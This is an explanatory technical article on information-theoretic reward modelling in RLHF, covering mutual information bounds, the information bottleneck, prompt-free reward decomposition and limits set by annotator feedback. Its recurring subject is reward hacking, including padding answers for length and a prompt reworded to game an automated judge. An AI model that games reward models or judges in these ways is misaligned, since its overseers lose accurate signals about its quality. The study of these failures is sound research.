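# Information-theoretic reward modelling in RLHF: mutual information, compression and reward hacking

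## Reward models, reward hacking and the basic quantities of information theory

Information-theoretic reward modelling applies information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to the reward models that help train chatbots. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons of responses to give each response to a prompt a single score. Developers then train a language model to score well on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A known weakness is that the language model can learn to raise its score in ways that nobody wanted. Some researchers have tried to use information theory to explain this failure, and others to prevent it.

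### The three stages of RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the classic recipe with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on roughly 10,000 example prompts with good responses, until it answers questions instead of extending them.

In the next stage, reward modelling, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives two reasons for collecting comparisons at this stage instead of more human-written example answers. Tone, politeness and safety rarely have one correct response that a person could write out, and judging two drafts is easier than composing an ideal one. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

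In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model (now called the policy) writes responses to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. For a prompt q and a response a, the policy π maximises

average of r(q, a) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the reference policy, the language model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Developers include the penalty because they do not fully trust r.

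By 2026 this recipe had become one part of a longer process. Lambert describes RLHF as the part that handles style and hard-to-quantify preferences, used alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs into scores for single responses. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b depend only on the difference between their scores:

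P(a beats b | q) = exp r(q, a) / [exp r(q, a) + exp r(q, b)] = σ(r(q, a) − r(q, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the average log loss over the annotators' choices:

loss = −log σ(r(q, chosen) − r(q, rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the model gives each response a probability of one half and the loss is 0.693 (with natural logarithms). If the chosen response leads by one point, its probability rises to 0.731 and the loss drops to 0.313. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.313. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities or the loss, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

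Developers usually build the network by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with a small layer that produces one number, the score. This layer takes in a vector S, called the representation, and computes the score as a weighted sum of its entries. Liu and colleagues report that S has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. The network therefore uses thousands of numbers to predict the preference label Y, a single bit that records which response the annotator preferred.

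### Reward hacking

Annotators tend to prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model trained on their choices may come to reward length itself. Suppose a reward model gives an answer one point for each relevant fact and one point for each hundred words. An answer with five facts in 200 words scores 7. Padding it to 600 words raises its score to 11, above the 10.5 for a much better answer with eight facts in 250 words. The score ranks ordinary answers reasonably well, because longer ones usually contain more facts. But the policy can add words without adding facts, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever scores highest, so it learns to write long answers.

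Length is a spurious feature here, meaning that it predicts the labels in the training data but is not what people want. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, give length bias as their example of a spurious feature, and observe that the same human choices can support several different reward models even when data are plentiful.

Reward hacking, also called reward overoptimisation, is training that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is the quality people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) expresses this as two inequalities, in which average proxy reward rises and average true reward falls from one optimisation step to the next. The paper also points out that this definition excludes some cases. In one production system, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's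 pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored favourably, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The strict definition does not apply because precision did not fall, though most people would still call this gaming the judge.

Reward hacking is different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, as Lambert stresses, but that reward is a flawed measure of the intended goal.

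*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal treatment of reward hacking. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A proxy can leave out part of the true reward without being hackable. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no change that raises it lowers the true total. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

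In that example, the robot can make only fixed choices of rooms. The condition for avoiding hackability is much stricter once policies may choose at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Practically every reward model is hackable by that standard, so it is more useful to ask how far training moves towards the policies on which proxy and true reward disagree.

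### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Eight imaginary comparisons, all equally likely, make the length example exact. In each, an annotator compares a first answer with a second and prefers the more detailed one.

| More detailed answer | Longer answer | Preferred answer (Y) | Comparisons out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | first | 3 |
| first | second | first | 1 |
| second | first | second | 1 |
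| second | second | second | 3 |

Write D for the first column and L for the second, and let the input X consist of both.

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone observes it:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The annotator prefers the first answer in four of the eight cases, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The input takes four values with probabilities 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8, so H(X) is 1.811 bits.

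Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

where H(A|B) is the entropy of A that remains, on average, once B is known. Detail settles the label completely, so I(D;Y) = 1 bit. Length helps a little. When the first answer is the longer one, the annotator prefers it three times in four; a three-to-one split has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and so I(L;Y) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

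Conditional mutual information is what two quantities still share once a third is known:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)

In the table, I(L;Y|D) = 0, so length adds no information about Y once we know which answer has more detail. The reverse is not true, since detail adds I(D;Y|L) = 0.811 bits when we already know length.

Those 0.189 bits are enough to affect a reward model. Suppose it has two inputs, one for detail and one for length, each equal to +1 when it favours the preferred answer and −1 when it does not. Over the eight comparisons, the detail input averages 1 and the length input averages 1/2. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent on the log loss therefore gives length half the weight of detail. Longer training raises the weight on detail much further but never brings the weight on length back to zero. The resulting reward model orders all eight pairs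 correctly, so its accuracy on them does not show that it also rewards length.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log₂ [P(i)/Q(i)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the one they would have if they were independent. For length and label, the actual probabilities are 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8, and independence would make each of them 1/4. The divergence is 0.75 · log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.5 = 0.189 bits, as before. Exchanging P and Q changes the result to 0.208 bits. In the RLHF penalty, P is the policy and Q is the reference policy, so the penalty is largest when the policy gives high probability to responses that are very unlikely under the reference policy.

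The data processing inequality is a theorem about chains. Suppose S depends on Y only through X, which one writes as the chain Y, X, S. Then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source if the processing has no other access to that source. Reward models meet this condition because they compute a representation from the text of the responses, without access to the annotator's label. (They compute one vector for each response, so for a comparison S stands for the pair of vectors.) A later layer therefore cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost. In the table, the full input carries 1 bit about the label, a representation that keeps only length carries 0.189 bits, and one that keeps length but flips one entry in ten at random carries 0.119 bits. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes the resulting trade-off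 between making a representation smaller and keeping what is relevant in it.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned that trade-off into a training objective. In the notation used here, one chooses how to compute S from X so as to maximise

I(S;Y) − β · I(X;S)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the input, with weight β. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) writes the objective in this form and calls the two quantities relevance and complexity. Tishby and colleagues minimised I(X;S) − β · I(S;Y), which puts β on the label term, so a large β means little compression in their paper and heavy compression here.

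Four candidate representations of the eight comparisons show the objective at work, with β set to one half:

| S keeps | I(X;S) | I(S;Y) | I(X;S) that remains once Y is known | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detail and length | 1.811 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.094 |
| detail only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| length only | 1 | 0.189 | 0.811 | −0.311 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only detail gives the best score for any β between 0 and 1. Above 1, the penalty for retaining information exceeds any possible gain in information about the label, so the best representation is an empty one. In every row, the first number is the sum of the next two. The same is true for any Markov chain Y → X → S: the information S retains about the input X is the sum of its information about the label, I(S;Y), and the remainder, I(X;S|Y), which does not concern the label.

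The objective defines relevance only through Y. In an example from Tishby and colleagues, the relevant part of a speech recording is the words if Y is the transcript, but the voice if Y is the speaker's identity. Similarly, if the annotator had preferred the longer answer in the two odd cases of the table, the same calculation would have kept length and discarded detail. Zaidi and colleagues add that the use of mutual information as a cost function in learning still lacks a complete and rigorous justification.

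The bottleneck still appeals to people who build reward models. A vector of several thousand entries can hold a lot of information unrelated to preference, and a policy can exploit any of it that affects the score. The bottleneck penalises all such information at once, so nobody has to list length, tone and formatting beforehand.

### Two claims about compression

Miao and colleagues built a reward model on this idea. They claim that a reward model is harder to hack when its representation discards content irrelevant to human preference.

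Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) come close to claiming the opposite in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis is that reward models get hacked because they are lossy compressions of human values, and that hacking is "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Wahi builds on the hypothesis but does not call hacking inevitable. He notes that a single score can preserve the whole ordering a task requires, and that the danger arises when the compression has dropped or misvalued something an optimiser can exploit.

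## Measuring the mutual information between preference labels and a representation

Testing both claims about compression requires measuring how much information a representation S retains about the label Y, I(S;Y), and about the input X, I(X;S). The loss of an ordinary reward model already gives a lower bound on I(S;Y). I(X;S) is much harder to measure, and for an ordinary network it is barely meaningful.

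### From loss to bits

By definition, I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S). The difficulty lies in H(Y|S), which depends on the true probability of each label given S, and nobody knows that. But any predictor g that turns S into a probability for the label can stand in for it, because its average log loss splits into two parts:

average of −log g(Y|S) = H(Y|S) + average KL(true probabilities ‖ g's probabilities)

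The divergence is never negative, so the loss is never below H(Y|S). Therefore

I(S;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average log loss

This is the Barber–Agakov bound. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) derive it in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* and observe that it becomes an equality when g matches the true probabilities. They also warn that it often can't be evaluated, because the leading entropy term is unknown. Preference data avoid this problem because the label is a single bit and whoever prepares the data can fix its entropy.

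*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the bound to reward models. The Bradley–Terry loss is the log loss in the formula, so ordinary training already raises a lower bound on information about the label. The network computes its scores from S alone, so the bound holds for S. The paper describes the constant as the entropy of the whole data distribution, including prompts and responses, but it should be H(Y). This error doesn't affect training, because the constant has no effect there, but it would make a measurement in bits wrong.

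Suppose a reward model has a loss of 0.55 nats on comparisons that it did not see in training, and H(Y) is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. The difference is 0.143 nats, which is 0.21 bits. With one bit of label entropy, the conversion is always 1 − loss/0.693:

| Held-out loss (nats) | Lower bound on I(S;Y) (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 |

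The comparisons must be held out from training. A large network can memorise its training labels and bring the training loss close to zero, and the formula would then give an estimate of nearly 1 bit. Sampling error is manageable. With 2,000 comparisons whose individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error of the estimate is 0.016 bits.

The bound can also be very loose. For example, suppose a reward model picks the preferred response in three comparisons out of four, always with a gap of 3 points between the two scores. It assigns a probability of 0.953 to the response it scores higher, far above its accuracy of 0.75, and its average loss is 0.799 nats. The resulting bound is −0.15 bits, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. Dividing every score by 2.73 doesn't change the rankings, but it lowers the probability to 0.75 and the loss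 to 0.562 nats, which raises the bound to 0.189 bits. Anyone measuring information should therefore fit the scaling factor on one held-out set and compute the loss on another.

### One label for two responses

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. In that format the label Y is always "first", so its entropy H(Y) is zero and no representation can carry information about it. Ordering each pair by a fair coin toss, and letting Y record the position of the preferred response, makes H(Y) exactly 1 bit, whatever the annotators chose. The loss does not change, because the Bradley–Terry model gives a response the same probability of winning in either position.

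Keeping the order in which annotators saw the responses can bias the mutual information estimate. If they picked the first response 60% of the time, the label entropy H(Y) would be 0.971 bits, so assuming 1 bit would inflate the estimate by 0.029 bits.

Y is the outcome of a comparison between two responses, so a single response has no label. S must therefore stand for the pair of response vectors, which Li and colleagues join into one vector.

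Measuring only one response's vector would give a different number. Suppose that each response is equally likely to be good or poor, that annotators always prefer a good response to a poor one, and that they choose at random between responses of equal quality. If S records quality, the two vectors together carry 0.5 bits about the label, because the responses differ in quality in half of the comparisons and the label is random in the rest. One vector carries only 0.189 bits, since a good response wins three times in four against a randomly drawn response.

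### The ceiling set by label noise

No representation can carry more than 1 bit about a label with an entropy of 1 bit, and annotation errors lower this ceiling. If errors flip a fraction p of the labels at random, then

I(S;Y) ≤ 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Zaidi and colleagues use the same expression for a binary signal sent through a channel that randomly flips bits. h(p), converted back to nats, is also the lowest average loss any reward model can reach on such data.

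| Labels flipped at random | Most information per comparison (bits) | Lowest possible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.325 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0.562 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 0.673 |

If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, a loss of 0.57 nats would be close to the best achievable, even though it looks poor. The loss of 0.55 nats in the earlier example would then be out of reach, except by luck in the sample. A dataset of 300,000 comparisons carries at most 37.5 kilobytes of information about people's preferences, and about 7 kilobytes if a quarter of the labels are random flips.

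Errors in the representation compound with errors in the labels. A representation that identifies the better response 90% of the time carries 0.531 bits about clean labels. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels reduces its agreement with them to 70% and the mutual information to 0.119 bits, although the network is the same. Comparing I(S;Y) across datasets therefore reflects both the quality of the reward model and the quality of the annotation.

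The ceiling of 0.189 bits assumes that errors are equally likely in every comparison. Real annotators probably disagree more about close calls. In the example of good and poor responses, half of the labels are certain and half are coin tosses. If we call one of two equal responses the right choice, a quarter of the labels are wrong on average, but the ceiling is 0.5 bits. The average error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model could learn from a dataset.

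### What comparisons cannot reveal

Even perfect labels leave part of the score undetermined. Adding a shift c(q) that depends only on the prompt q does not change the loss, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and the shift cancels. The labels therefore carry no information about c. A reward model can learn which of two answers to a medical question is better without learning whether both are sound or both are dangerous. This makes averages of raw scores over different prompts hard to interpret, though it does not affect which response the policy should favour for a given prompt.

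Comparisons also provide little information about the size of a large gap. A gap of 10 points gives the preferred response a probability of 0.99995, so widening the gap to a million points lowers the loss by less than 0.0001 nats.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, give an example where this matters. A reward model scores response a at 1,000,000 and response b at 0 on one prompt in a thousand, and scores a at 0 and b at 1 on all the others. On average, a scores 999 points higher, yet b is the better response for 99.9% of prompts. They conclude that one should average preferences, not scores, over prompts.

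### Separating the reward that ignores the prompt

Mao and colleagues are mainly concerned that a reward model may score responses almost independently of the prompt. Most pairs of responses appear in the training data with only one prompt, so widening the gap between their scores lowers the loss even if the model ignores the prompt. They tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in two of its training datasets with other prompts from the same data. The score gaps between chosen and rejected responses stayed centred near their original values. This is a bad sign because a response that is excellent for one prompt can be useless for another.

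Their remedy starts by splitting the gap into two parts:

Δ(q, a, b) = Δ_free(a, b) + Δ_prompt(q, a, b)

Mao and colleagues explain Δ_free as the model's preference when the prompt is unknown, and Δ_prompt as what the prompt adds. To define the split, they draw a random label from the Bradley–Terry probability of each part and impose two conditions:

- The label from Δ_prompt shares no information with a label drawn from the model's average preference over prompts.
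- The label from Δ_free shares exactly as much information with that average preference as with the model's full preference.

An absurd solution also meets both conditions. If Δ_prompt is infinite and Δ_free is minus infinity, both labels are constants and share no information with anything. Mao and colleagues exclude it by also maximising the entropy of the label from Δ_prompt. They then prove that an optimal split satisfies, for every pair of responses,

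average over prompts of σ(Δ(q, a, b) − Δ_free(a, b)) = 1/2

After the subtraction, the model favours neither response on average. The left side falls steadily as Δ_free grows, so a binary search can find the right value without training another network. In the example with the million-point score, that value is about −1, a modest preference for b.

This split is not the only one that satisfies the mutual-information conditions. They apply to labels pooled over the whole dataset, so a split could still favour one response within individual pairs as long as these biases cancel overall. The algorithm uses the stricter requirement of balance within each pair.

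The average also needs a distribution over prompts that could have led to these two responses. Developers can compute this distribution if they generated the responses with their own language model. For other data, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. The size of the prompt-free part depends partly on this fixed weight. For example, if the original prompt gets all the weight, the entire gap counts as prompt-free.

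The method first updates the reward model on comparisons with a small or negative Δ_free. If Δ_free is negative, the prompt-free part of the reward favours the rejected response, so an update either strengthens the model's use of the prompt or weakens that mistaken preference. If Δ_free is large, the loss may already be close to zero, or the gap may come mostly from a feature such as length, which an update would reinforce. The method returns these comparisons to the pool and may retry them a limited number of times. It separates small values from large ones by clustering each batch into two groups and smoothing the boundary between them over successive steps.

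Mao and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. They compared it with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data. The figures are average accuracies in percent over three runs:

| Training data | Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
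|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, longer response preferred in 80% | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 50.6 | – | 55.8 |
| SHP with reversed copies | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 46.4 | – | 51.6 |
| SHP | LLaMA-3-8B | 63 | 67 | 72 |
| SHP | Mistral-7B | 55 | 58 | 64 |
| RLHFlow, 300,000 comparisons | LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| RLHFlow, 300,000 comparisons | Mistral-7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |

SHP and RLHFlow are open preference datasets. To make the reversed copies, Mao and colleagues duplicated comparisons, added a request to each prompt for the longest or shortest possible response, and swapped the label to match. If a model ignores prompts, each copy contradicts its original. Training on the original comparisons alone gave 52.0%, so the method recovered nearly all of the loss caused by the copies.

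The gains are consistent and mostly much larger than the variation between runs, but the small models remain weak. Even after the improvement on the length-biased data, the model ranked only 31.1% of RewardBench's hard chat comparisons and 45.1% of its safety comparisons correctly, both worse than guessing.

Better reward models also led to better responses. In one test, a language model wrote 32 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbots, was 44.7%, against 35.8% with ordinary training and 41.1% with RRM. When the reward models selected training data for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses, the lead over RRM shrank to 1.1 points (40.6% against 39.5%), about the size of the variation between runs. None of these tests tracks proxy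 and true reward as optimisation grows stronger, so they are evidence about the reward model's quality but only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

The prompt-free part of a reward is not necessarily spurious. An insult or a garbled sentence is a fault under almost any prompt, and a reward model should penalise it. Conversely, a model could learn to favour length only for certain prompts, and that bias would appear in the prompt-related part. Mao and colleagues note a different limitation, which is that they assume the reward is the sum of the two parts. For this reason, they use the split only to choose training examples and do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

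### Why information about the input is harder to measure

An ordinary reward model is deterministic, so the same text always produces the same vector S. Different texts almost always produce different vectors, even if the difference is tiny. In principle, S therefore identifies the text, and I(X;S) equals the full entropy of the input, both before and after training and in nearly every layer. If the input is continuous, I(X;S) is usually infinite.

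The eight comparisons from the previous section show that the mutual information I(X;S) between the input and the representation can be the same whether length affects the representation slightly or strongly. Let D and L be +1 or −1 according to which answer is more detailed and which is longer, and let the representation be the single number S = D + 0.001·L. Length hardly affects S, but the four possible inputs still give four different values, so I(X;S) is 1.811 bits. It is also 1.811 bits when the coefficient of L is 1.5, and it drops to 1 bit only when the coefficient is exactly zero.

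Adding noise gives more sensible values. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, S still shows which answer has more detail, but it carries less than a ten-thousandth of a bit about length beyond that. With noise of standard deviation 0.0001, S again carries the full 1.811 bits. The result now depends on the noise as much as on the network. Rounding S to a grid has the same problem, because the result depends on the cell width. Poole and colleagues, citing work by Saxe and others, call existing estimators brittle because their settings can affect the scientific conclusions.

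A further obstacle is statistical. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method will with at least 96% probability return no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

With 300,000 samples, the limit is 30 nats, or about 44 bits. A long response can easily contain hundreds of bits of information, and certifying 200 of them would take about 10²⁹ samples.

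The proof uses the fact that the number of rare values missing from a sample cannot be determined from the sample itself. For any distribution with a great many possible values, McAllester and Stratos construct another with only a small multiple of N² values that produces nearly indistinguishable samples of size N. This smaller distribution has an entropy of roughly 2 ln N, and a method that must be correct for every distribution has to allow for the possibility that the sample came from it. Methods that make assumptions about the distribution can avoid the limit, but their results then depend on those assumptions.

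The theorem does not limit the measurement of I(S;Y), because I(S;Y) cannot exceed 0.693 nats. Since H(Y) is known, the calculation also needs only an upper bound on H(Y|S), which the cross-entropy loss provides. McAllester and Stratos show that cross-entropy estimates from samples can give meaningful upper bounds on entropy even when the entropy is large. Measuring I(X;S) this way would require estimating both entropies, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

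Upper bounds on I(X;S) become available once the network adds noise of a known form to S. Poole and colleagues describe one that compares the distribution of S for each input with a fixed reference distribution q(s):

I(X;S) ≤ average over inputs of KL(p(s|x) ‖ q(s))

This bound exceeds the true value by the divergence between the overall distribution of S and q(s), so a poor choice of q can make a representation look far more informative than it is. The bound is infinite for a deterministic network and a smooth q, so reward models with a bottleneck need a noisy representation. Li and colleagues use another upper bound, CLUB, to limit how much information S carries about one specified bias.

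### Usable information

Mutual information counts everything that an unlimited observer could work out from S. A reward model's last layer only forms a weighted sum. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes such limits into account. Choose a family V of predictors and define

I_V(S → Y) = lowest loss in V without S − lowest loss in V with S

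*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates the idea with encryption. Encrypting a text preserves its mutual information with any label, since anyone with the key can restore the text, but a reader without the key can no longer use that information. Decryption makes it usable again. Computation can therefore increase usable information, but it cannot increase mutual information, by the data processing inequality. The two measures are equal if V contains every possible function.

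*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that S may contain a great deal of information about Y that linear predictors cannot use. For example, suppose S consists of two independent coin tosses, each recorded as +1 or −1, and Y is their product. The mutual information is 1 bit, but no weighted sum of the entries predicts Y better than chance, so the linearly usable information is zero. Adding the product to S as a third entry raises the linearly usable information to 1 bit.

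The loss-to-bits conversion fits this definition closely. Take V to be all Bradley–Terry models whose score is a weighted sum of the entries of S. With all weights at zero, such a model gives every response a probability of one half and has a loss of 1 bit. The 0.21 bits in the earlier example therefore estimate how much information a linear layer can use, and the estimate is low if training has not found the best weights. A more flexible predictor might extract more from the same S. The linear figure is arguably more relevant to reward hacking, because only information that affects the score can influence the policy. It also avoids the statistical obstacles above. Xu and colleagues show that one can estimate usable information from samples with guarantees on the error, even in high dimensions.

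Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta applied the measure to datasets in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), treating a dataset as difficult for a model when it contains little information that the model can use. They found that, in a popular dataset for detecting hate speech, just 50 potentially offensive words contain most of the information that the language model BERT can use to predict the label. A similar test for preference data would train one predictor on response length alone and compare its usable information with the full model's.

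The same approach could measure how many bits of information the prompt adds. If a predictor that sees only the two responses reaches a loss of 0.60 nats and one that also sees the prompt reaches 0.55, the responses alone provide 0.13 bits about the label and the prompt adds 0.07. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines this kind of increment as usable conditional information. It measures what a family of predictors can extract from the data, whereas the split by Mao and colleagues describes how one trained reward model behaves.

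Ethayarajh and his co-authors also defined a value for single examples. For a comparison with randomised order, it is 1 + log₂ P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the other, the comparison contributes 0.55 bits. If it scores the chosen response one point lower, the comparison contributes −0.90 bits, which is worse than the zero bits from assigning each response a probability of 0.5. The usable information is the average of these values over all comparisons.

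That average applies only to the distribution of comparisons it was computed on. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* warns against treating the average over a subset as the usable information of that subset, because the subset has a different distribution from the training data. Reinforcement learning creates a much larger mismatch, since it moves the policy towards responses that annotators never compared. A reward model with 0.21 bits on held-out comparisons may carry far less information about which of those responses people would prefer, and measuring how much requires new labels.

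## What is lost between human values and preference labels

A representation could carry all the information in the preference labels and still miss much of what people value, because the labels record it imperfectly. Annotators overlook mistakes, work under time pressure and can usually express only a choice between two responses. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) uses this loss of information to derive limits on learning, and Wang and colleagues use it to explain reward hacking.

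### The annotator as a channel

Cao models human feedback as a communication channel with two stages:

U → H → Y

U is what people really want in a given case, H is the annotator's judgment (not entropy, in this section), and Y is the feedback. Suppose an annotator has two minutes to compare two programs and prefers the first because it looks cleaner. If the first program has a bug the annotator misses, information is lost between U and H. If the annotator thinks both programs are poor, the preference label cannot record that judgment, and information is lost between H and Y.

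Each stage has a capacity. Cognitive capacity is the largest I(U;H) that any admissible way of judging could achieve in a given context. Articulation capacity is the largest I(H;Y) that any admissible way of expressing the judgment could achieve. By the data processing inequality, the feedback carries no more information about the target than the smaller of the two:

I(U;Y) ≤ min(cognitive capacity, articulation capacity)

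Averaging the right-hand side over contexts gives the total capacity C. However much the annotator understood, C is at most 1 bit for ordinary preference labels, the limit given in the previous section. A label can convey less than C about the target. If it reflects only the annotator's fondness for bullet points, it may carry a full bit about the annotator's judgment and no information about the target.

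Shannon defined capacity by holding the channel fixed and finding the inputs that use it best, whereas Cao holds the distribution of targets fixed and finds the best admissible channel. Cao's capacity depends on how varied the targets are, so a figure measured for an annotator on one set of targets may not apply to another. Cao leaves measurement to future work, and there appears to be no published estimate yet. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so the assumptions behind its theorems deserve close scrutiny.

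### A lower bound on risk

The lower bound uses a set of M possible targets, each paired with an action that suits it. Cao calls this set a separable codebook if two conditions hold:

- The action paired with a target has a loss of at most ε for that target.
- The same action has a loss of at least ε + Δ for every other target.

Losses run from 0 to 1. Cao also assumes that no action, whether or not it is in the codebook, can have a loss below ε + Δ for more than one target. A random draw then selects one of the M targets, the annotator gives feedback about it, and the learner chooses an action. The risk R is the learner's average loss. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information, gives

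R ≥ (ε + Δ) · [1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M]

with C in bits. (Cao uses natural logarithms, which turn the 1 into ln 2.) If the bracket is negative, the bound is zero.

With 1,024 targets, a capacity of 2 bits, ε = 0 and Δ = 1, identifying the target takes 10 bits. The feedback supplies at most 2, so at least 8 bits of uncertainty remain. If the learner picks the wrong target with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 + 10p bits, because it takes up to one bit to specify whether the learner is right and up to ten more to identify the target when the learner is wrong. Therefore 8 ≤ 1 + 10p, and p is at least 0.7. Each error incurs a loss of 1, so the risk is also at least 0.7.

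Capacity alone does not determine the risk. With 1,024 possible targets, a channel that reports the correct one with probability 0.286, and otherwise a random wrong one, transmits 2 bits and allows a risk of 0.714. A choice among four options also transmits at most 2 bits, but it has only four possible signals, so the learner can be right about at most four of the targets and its risk is at least 0.996.

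The figure of 0.7 also depends on treating every error as total failure. Cao's construction for rankings is less dramatic. Seven responses have 5,040 possible orders, and two of these orders may disagree on only one of the 21 pairs, so Δ is 1/21. With 2 bits of capacity, the bound says only that the learner misorders at least 3.6% of pairs on average. (A smaller codebook of orders that differ more could give a stronger bound.)

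Rearranging the inequality gives the capacity needed to reach a chosen risk. With Δ = 1, a risk of 0.1 requires at least 8 bits for 1,024 targets and at least 17 bits for about a million. Cao concludes that systems meant to serve people with many different values will need richer feedback.

### Whether more labels can cross the bound

The number of labels, m, does not appear in the bound, and Cao infers that adding labels cannot by itself lower the risk below the bound. This is true in the theorem's setting, but that setting is unlike RLHF. The learner receives one piece of feedback about a target and then acts. For datasets of m labels, the paper draws a new target for every label. The bound does not depend on m because labels about other targets do not help the learner identify this one.

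In RLHF, many labels bear on the same values. If people prefer honest answers to flattering ones, that preference affects thousands of comparisons. Suppose that m labels concern the same target and that their errors are independent. Together they can carry up to mC bits about it, and the bound becomes

R ≥ (ε + Δ) · [1 − (mC + 1)/log₂ M]

For the example with 1,024 targets and 2 bits per label:

| Labels about the same target | Most information (bits) | Lower bound on risk |
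|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

Zero risk is achievable in this case, although a lower bound of zero does not prove it. If the targets are numbered in binary and each label reveals a different pair of the ten digits, five labels identify the target exactly.

Noise raises the number of labels needed but doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose each label answers a yes-or-no question about one of the target's ten digits, and random errors flip a quarter of the answers. Asking each question 51 times and taking the majority answer identifies the target with a probability above 99%. This takes 510 labels, which is very few for a preference dataset. Cao's model also assumes independent errors, so the claim about labels fails under the model's own assumptions when the labels share a target.

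The claim does hold if the labels share their errors. Suppose annotators form a single judgment H and every label repeats it. Then

I(U; Y₁, …, Y_m) ≤ I(U;H)

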